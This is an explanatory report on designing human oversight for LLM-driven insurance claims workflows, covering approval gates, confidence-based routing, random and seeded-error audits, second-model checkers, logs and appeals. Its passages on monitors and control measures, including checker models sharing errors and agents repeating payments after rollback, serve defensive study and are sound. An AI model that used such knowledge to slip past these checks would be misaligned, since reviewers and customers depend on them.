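More specific training would teach people which tasks a model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined why an earlier attempt had failed to improve people's accuracy when they answered questions with an LLM. They judged whether a type of task was worth teaching by two measures:

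$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors of this type}}{\text{all the model's errors}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors of this type}}{\text{correct answers of this type}}$$

They looked for problem types with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of them wrong. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned GPT-4o's weak spot perfectly would still get no help with the other 89% of its errors. A firm that changes models would also have to find the new model's weak spots and teach reviewers about them.

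Finding the patterns automatically was difficult. One method, which used an LLM to describe the failures, came close to identifying the known patterns, but the method from the earlier attempt did not.

In a user study, teaching people the patterns made them better at predicting when the LLM would fail but did not make them more accurate when they worked with it. Stringham and colleagues explain that a person may know she shouldn't trust the model on a problem and still be unable to solve it. Avoiding the model can also make her less accurate. At an error ratio of 0.5, two-thirds of the answers she avoids would have been correct, so she gains only if she gets fewer than a third of those problems wrong herself. Knowing the patterns could still help a claims handler, because she could pass a doubtful file to a specialist instead of deciding it alone.

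### Why the results conflict

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement about judging first. Yan's trainee teachers could reread the scenario and find the notes and finished work that contradicted the bad advice. The doctors could replay a heart sound, but if they remained unsure, they had no other evidence to check. If this is the reason, judging first should help more with an insurance claim, where reviewers can check the policy and the plumber's note, than with a vague photograph of a stain. Nobody has tested this directly by using the same people and varying only the evidence.

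Reviewers' expertise also affects how often they catch errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, both the inexperienced and the most experienced readers gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right only 19.8% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 45.5% of the time. A screen that helps specialists could therefore fail with junior staff.

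*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they gave these lower trust ratings on average than correct ones. It suggests that differences in task and expertise may explain why the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study, by contrast, relied little on AI overall.

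The errors in these experiments also differ in kind and frequency from those in business workflows. In most of the experiments, people saw a wrong answer they could reject, so the results don't show whether the same changes would help someone notice a missing fact. Half the advice in Yan's experiment was wrong, as were half the recommendations in the nudge trial. If only one draft in a hundred is wrong, a handler may stop reading the links, explanations or ratings long before she reaches it.

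## How can a workflow be arranged so that errors are found and someone answers for them?

An insurer can catch more errors by checking outputs before mistakes spread, sending the riskiest cases to a person and regularly measuring what its reviewers miss. Someone can answer for the remaining errors only if they can stop the system and have records showing what went wrong. Researchers have tested review gates, selective review and some incentives, though mostly outside insurance. Much of the advice on monitoring, ownership and correction has little experimental support.

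### Deciding which steps need approval

Suppose the household insurer is redesigning its claims workflow. The model will request missing documents, summarise the file, decide whether the policy covers the loss, draft a letter and save the summary to the customer's record. Before launch, the insurer has to decide which steps can take effect without a person's approval, based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone.

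| Step | Harm from a mistake | Can the insurer undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document | A short delay | Yes | Runs without approval |
| Pay a claim under £300 | A small loss | Rarely | Runs without approval, with random audits |
| Summarise the file | Depends on later steps | Yes, until another step uses it | A handler checks the key facts |
| Refuse a claim | Possibly severe | Only if someone notices | A handler approves it |
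| Save the summary to the customer's record | Errors in later claims | With difficulty | Runs only after a handler's check |

This is an illustration, and the right limits depend on the insurer's own costs and error rates. The insurer should treat a refusal as permanent even though the customer can appeal, because many customers never do. An approval step is worth having only if the reviewer passes the break-even test in section 7.

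### Where to put the gates

A gate is most useful just before a later step uses an output, or before the output takes effect outside the company. In this workflow, the handler would read the plumber's note and confirm the cause of the damage before the model decides whether the policy covers it. She would then have only one fact to check, whereas if she waited for the finished letter, she would have to spot an error about the cause in a page of reasoning that depends on it.

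Undoing an agent's work often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed agent runs and judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been sufficient in only 35. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. They also note that an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. The insurer therefore needs a gate before large payments, and its payment software should block a second payment on the same claim. It should identify duplicates by claim number, because the agent may word its request differently the second time.

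### An experiment with human gates

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested approval gates in social science research. Groups of AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote studies using four large datasets on health and population. In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption. In another 100, a person had to approve the research question, the method and the final paper. These runs also used fixed code, rather than code written by the model, to prepare the data and run the statistics. Three experts found critical failures in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the gated ones.

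The 16% excludes flawed studies that someone at a gate refused to approve, because Zhu and colleagues counted those runs as successes if the error went no further. In 35 of the gated runs, the study's method could not support its causal claim. Since only 16 runs counted as failures, people must have stopped at least 19 flawed studies. At most 65 gated runs therefore produced a sound study, compared with 28 of the uninterrupted ones. For the insurer, stopping a wrongful refusal is much better than sending it, but a handler still has to settle the claim.

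The experts did not know which arrangement had produced each study, but they could probably have guessed in some cases, because only a gated run could end with a documented refusal to approve.

Gates and fixed code changed together in the main experiment. To separate their effects, the researchers ran another 80 studies, 20 for each combination. The table shows the share that failed.

| | Human gates | No gates |
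|---|---|---|
| Fixed code processes the data | 20% | 35% |
| The model processes the data | 45% | 70% |

Averaged over both ways of processing data, gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points. With 40 runs with gates and 40 without, the 95% confidence interval is about −1 to 41 points, so the effect could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for fixed code, which lowered the rate by 30 points, with an interval of about 9 to 51. An insurer can use fixed code to look up the excess, apply the policy limit and add up the payment.

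The gains also varied between datasets. Failures fell from 88% to 16% on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which few published studies use, and from 64% to 20% on a widely used survey of older Chinese adults. With 25 runs in each group, the difference between these gains could be due to chance, but it gives the insurer some reason to put extra gates on unusual claims. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at each gate or whether different people would have made the same decisions.

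### Choosing which cases a person reviews

Once the workflow is running, handlers won't have time to read every letter properly, so the insurer can rank claims by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. A 30% chance of a £50 mistake costs £15 on average. A 2% chance of wrongly refusing a family whose house is uninhabitable, a £50,000 mistake, costs £1,000 on average. The handler should look at the family's claim first, even though the model is much more likely to be right about it.

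To do this, the insurer has to estimate the chance of an error, and many systems use the model's stated confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. Sixteen AI systems answered questions about 750 patient cases, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system also stated its confidence as a percentage, and any case where that fell below a threshold would go to a person.

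Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. People had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5 to show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were chosen at random, its confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Neither signal was strong, since chance alone would give 50%.

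If $r$ is the share of cases that people review, $a$ the accuracy of the cases they don't review and $h$ the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

$$\text{reliability} = (1-r)a + rh$$

For Sonnet 5, this gives $0.704 \times 0.84 + 0.296 \times 0.90 \approx 0.86$. The 0.90 for $h$ is an assumption, because nobody reviewed the cases. $h$ includes correct answers that the reviewer leaves alone as well as errors she fixes, so it differs from a catch rate. If half the reviewed cases were wrong and she changed 5% of the correct answers to wrong ones, she would need to catch 85% of the errors to get 90% of cases right. That is demanding, given the catch rates in section 4.

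Sonnet 5's arrangement would still have met the target if reviewers had gotten only 68% of their cases right, but GPT-5.4's would have needed them to get 81% right. An insurer should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on either arrangement.

A model's stated confidence can be wrong in two ways that need different remedies. Suppose the insurer lets 8,000 letters go out unread because the model gives each a confidence score of 95%, but only 80% are right. The insurer expects 400 errors and gets 1,600. If wrong letters tend to have lower scores than right ones, the insurer can fix this by checking a sample and raising the score required to send a letter unread. If wrong and right letters have the same scores, no threshold will separate them, and the insurer needs another signal, such as the type of claim.

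Confidence scores can also be too coarse. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the researchers' requirement sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence scores predicted its errors better. Yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold sent them far more cases than the target required. For the same reason, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 at a single target is a rough measure.

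Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A threshold that just meets a target on one set of cases may miss it on the next. Across a range of targets, 46% of the thresholds met the target on the second half when the researchers aimed exactly for it, compared with 95% when they aimed five points higher. An insurer would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

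The right amount of review also varies within a task. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a model extracted 16 kinds of facts from police crash reports. For six kinds, at least 90% of the model's positive findings were correct without human review. To reach 90% for findings that a vehicle was going the wrong way, people would have had to review 72.2% of them. The insurer could set separate thresholds for the cause of the damage and the date of the loss.

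That study also shows the risk of checking a model against old records. For eight of the nine kinds of facts that the researchers could compare, almost every finding seemed to need review when it was checked against the incomplete official crash data. All nine kinds needed less review when the findings were checked against people's reading of the reports. An insurer that tests its model against past decisions may be counting its former handlers' mistakes as the model's.

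### Random audits

If staff review only the cases that a model flags, they can't catch errors in the rest. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for a US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the payment-error target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 met it if staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

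A random audit can show how many errors the insurer is missing. Each month, the insurer draws letters at random, including some that no handler has read. An experienced handler decides each claim from the original file before she sees the letter, so that the model's answer doesn't influence her. If she finds no errors in 300 letters, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of a clean sample is only

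$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of error-free letters gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate. But a 1% error rate means 100 wrong letters in 10,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue (see section 2), and that the auditor misses nothing. If she detects only 80% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

The same audit can measure how well flagging works. Suppose the model flags 2,000 of 10,000 letters, and experts find 240 errors among them. An audit of 300 unflagged letters finds 6 errors, or 2%, which suggests about 160 errors among all 8,000 unflagged letters. On that estimate, the model flagged about 60% of all errors. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 76%.

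### Seeded errors

Random audits measure the catch rate slowly because most of the letters in a sample are correct. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, measure it faster. The insurer could take closed claims, change the excess in some drafts, leave the plumber's remark out of others, and mix these drafts into the handlers' normal work. If handlers catch 24 of 60 seeded errors, their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 53%. The mix should also include drafts that experts have confirmed as correct, so that the insurer can measure the false override rate.

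Airports already test screeners with software called threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary bags. It records whether the screener responds, then displays a message that the picture was artificial. The mammogram study in section 5 similarly added known cancers to radiologists' ordinary work. The method is therefore practical, but its results in airports and hospitals don't show how many errors a claims handler would catch.

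Seeded errors can also distort the catch rate they are meant to measure, because they make errors more common. Suppose 1% of letters are wrong and the seeds raise this to 2%. Under section 5's model of a reviewer who adjusts perfectly to how common errors are, the catch rate would rise from about 10% to 17%. Spreading the seeds over several months reduces this effect, though the insurer may welcome the extra vigilance. The seeds should resemble errors that auditors have found in real letters, since a crude mistake is easier to spot than a missing remark.

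Testing should be repeated, because people's use of a system can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which judges in Kentucky followed a risk tool's recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The insurer also shouldn't use small samples to rank its staff. A handler who catches 5 of 12 seeded errors has a measured rate of 42%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 68%.

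A false refusal must never reach a customer, so the insurer needs safeguards before it starts:

- Seeded cases use copies of closed claims with fictional names and account details.
- The software that sends letters and payments holds every seeded case, whatever the handler decides.
- A small team outside the claims department keeps the list of seeds and tests the hold before each round.
- After the handler decides, the system tells her the case was a test and removes it from customer records, business statistics and any data used to train models.

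The insurer should tell handlers that it seeds errors in some cases, without saying which ones. Otherwise they may see the programme as a trap.

### A second model as checker

A second model can read every letter, which the handlers can't. Patel and colleagues calculate that if five models are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The calculation again assumes that the models' errors are independent. If 2% of claims mislead all five models, perhaps because the plumber's handwriting is hard to read, the vote will be wrong at least 2% of the time.

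A checking model bought from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In the multiple-choice tests by Kim and colleagues, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Kim and colleagues also graded models by using other models' answers as the answer key. The grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they counted shared wrong answers as right. They underrated more accurate models by marking some right answers as wrong. An insurer that uses a cheap model to check a better one could therefore delay many sound letters.

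A checker is more likely to help if it works from different evidence. Wang and colleagues judged that three controls could have addressed most of the failures they studied: a separate checker that read the evidence the agents had ignored, a fixed statement of the task, and a fresh comparison of the agents' beliefs with the systems they were using. But this is Claude's assessment of the records, and nobody tested the controls.

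The insurer could give the checker the original file without the first model's summary and ask it for the cause of the damage. Ordinary software would then compare the two answers and send disagreements to a handler. To test whether this helps, the insurer can give the checker and the handlers the same drafts with planted errors, then count the errors that both miss.

### Looking for patterns across tasks and customers

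Some faults are too rare to stand out in any single task. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals monitor a model by capability, such as summarising or translating, instead of checking each task separately. In their hypothetical example, a model occasionally leaves information out of hospital summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. Only the combined figures show that this happens when the input is too long, and the hospital fixes the problem in all three tasks by shortening the input.

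Suppose the insurer uses one model to summarise water, fire and theft claims. It normally expects omissions in 1% of summaries, but auditors find them in 6 of 300 summaries for each type of claim. At the normal rate, a given type would have at least 6 omissions by chance about 8% of the time, so no single result is alarming. But there would be at least 18 in 900 across all three types only about 0.5% of the time. Combining the figures could hide a problem that affected only theft claims, so the insurer should look at both the combined and separate figures. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need monitoring by task. Their framework is a proposal that they did not test in a hospital.

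The insurer also needs to monitor outcomes by group (see section 7), but an ordinary audit is usually too small to detect differences between groups. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 4% of claims from customers who write in imperfect English and 2% of claims from others. The insurer would have to audit about 1,100 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The insurer can start with the refusal rates it already records, which it should compare separately for each type of claim, since combined figures can hide adverse impact (see section 3). A gap doesn't prove bias, because the claims may differ, but it shows where to audit more closely. The insurer can then copy a set of claims and change only the quality of the English, just as the hiring audits in section 3 changed only the names.

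### A named owner and a useful log

When an auditor finds a pattern, someone has to act on it. When a vendor and an insurer share responsibility for oversight, as provider and deployer do under the EU AI Act (see section 8), the vendor can blame the insurer's handlers after a failure while the insurer blames the vendor's screen. A named owner at the insurer can prevent this if she can get information from both companies and act on it.

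She should be able to stop one type of letter, restore an earlier prompt or shut down the whole system without asking a manager whose targets depend on the system's output. The insurer should also decide before launch what will trigger a pause, such as two wrongful refusals with the same cause. Kellogg and colleagues recommend naming the person accountable for finding out why a model's performance has declined. They also recommend that staff practise important tasks without AI, since an organisation can't easily switch off a model if nobody can do the work without it. These recommendations are sensible, but the paper does not test them.

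To find the cause of an error, the owner needs a log of what the reviewer saw and did. For each letter, it should contain the model and prompt versions, the source documents, the draft, any warnings on the screen, the handler's changes and the time she spent. If the log contains only "approved, 14:32", the owner can't tell whether the plumber's note was available to the handler, though even a full log doesn't prove that she read it.

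Logs should also include failures in the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs. In 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the managing agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers had usually blamed a different agent. Records of each step, like those Barrak kept in the study described in section 2, can prevent such mistakes.

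### Appeals and past cases

An appeal can correct one decision and reveal errors in many others. Suppose a customer appeals an insurer's refusal of her water claim in June, and her plumber confirms that a hose burst. The workflow's owner checks the log and finds that the model has treated any mention of damp as evidence of a slow leak since an edit to the prompt in April. The insurer has refused 600 water claims since that edit.

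The insurer shouldn't wait for the other customers to appeal. If only 5% of wrongly refused customers appeal, three successful appeals suggest about 60 wrongful refusals. The insurer can search for every refused claim that mentions damp and have a handler decide each one again from the original documents. She should also check a random sample of the remaining refusals, in case the search missed some. The insurer then has to pay the customers it wrongly refused and correct every record that copied the false summary, including later letters that cite it.

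Someone other than the person who approved the refusal should hear the appeal, and should read the customer's evidence before the model's reasoning. The insurer should also record who appeals. If older customers rarely do, the insurer can learn little from that about how well the model treats them. This advice is based on how errors spread, without a trial to show how many past mistakes these steps would find.

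### Does accountability reduce automation bias?

*AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) recommends strong accountability for the people who use a system, so that they rely on good reasons instead of deferring to it. Psychologists tested this idea on automated flight systems in the 1990s, for example in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports two studies in which students and commercial pilots carried out simulated flight tasks. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

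Employers may not be able to produce the same result by telling people they are accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were and found no significant effect on their performance. The link appeared only when the researchers later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Conscientious pilots may feel more accountable and also check more, whatever their employer tells them. Adding "you are responsible for this decision" above the insurer's approve button may therefore achieve little.

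There is better evidence that incentives matter. Among the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people from a website for small paid jobs and gave them tasks they had no stake in. The four that found no bias used experts doing familiar work. The survey suggests that much of the bias arose because people had no reason to check. But the experts also knew more about the task, so the comparison can't separate motivation from skill. The doctors in section 4 also followed bad advice despite their expertise.

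Shaw and Nave's experiment in section 4 gives more direct support, because people rejected faulty advice more often when they received both a bonus and immediate feedback.

In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They were less likely to correct a wrong figure if doing so took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Many approval screens create this problem, because approving a letter takes one click while changing it means rewriting the text and filling in a form.

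The insurer can bring the effort of rejecting a draft closer to that of approving it by letting handlers reject a draft with one click and pass it to a colleague. Time spent on a rejected draft should not count against a daily target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing decisions in which the person agreed with the system as well as those in which they disagreed. If managers ask for explanations only after an override, handlers will learn that approval is safer. Managers should also judge overrides by how many were right, since rewarding every override would encourage handlers to spoil good letters.

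An insurer could test whether accountability helps its own staff by telling a randomly chosen half of its handlers that they will have to explain a random sample of their decisions, including approvals, to an experienced colleague. After three months, it could compare how often each half caught seeded errors and how often each wrongly overrode correct drafts. If both rates were higher among the handlers told they would have to explain their decisions, the requirement might only have made them more suspicious.
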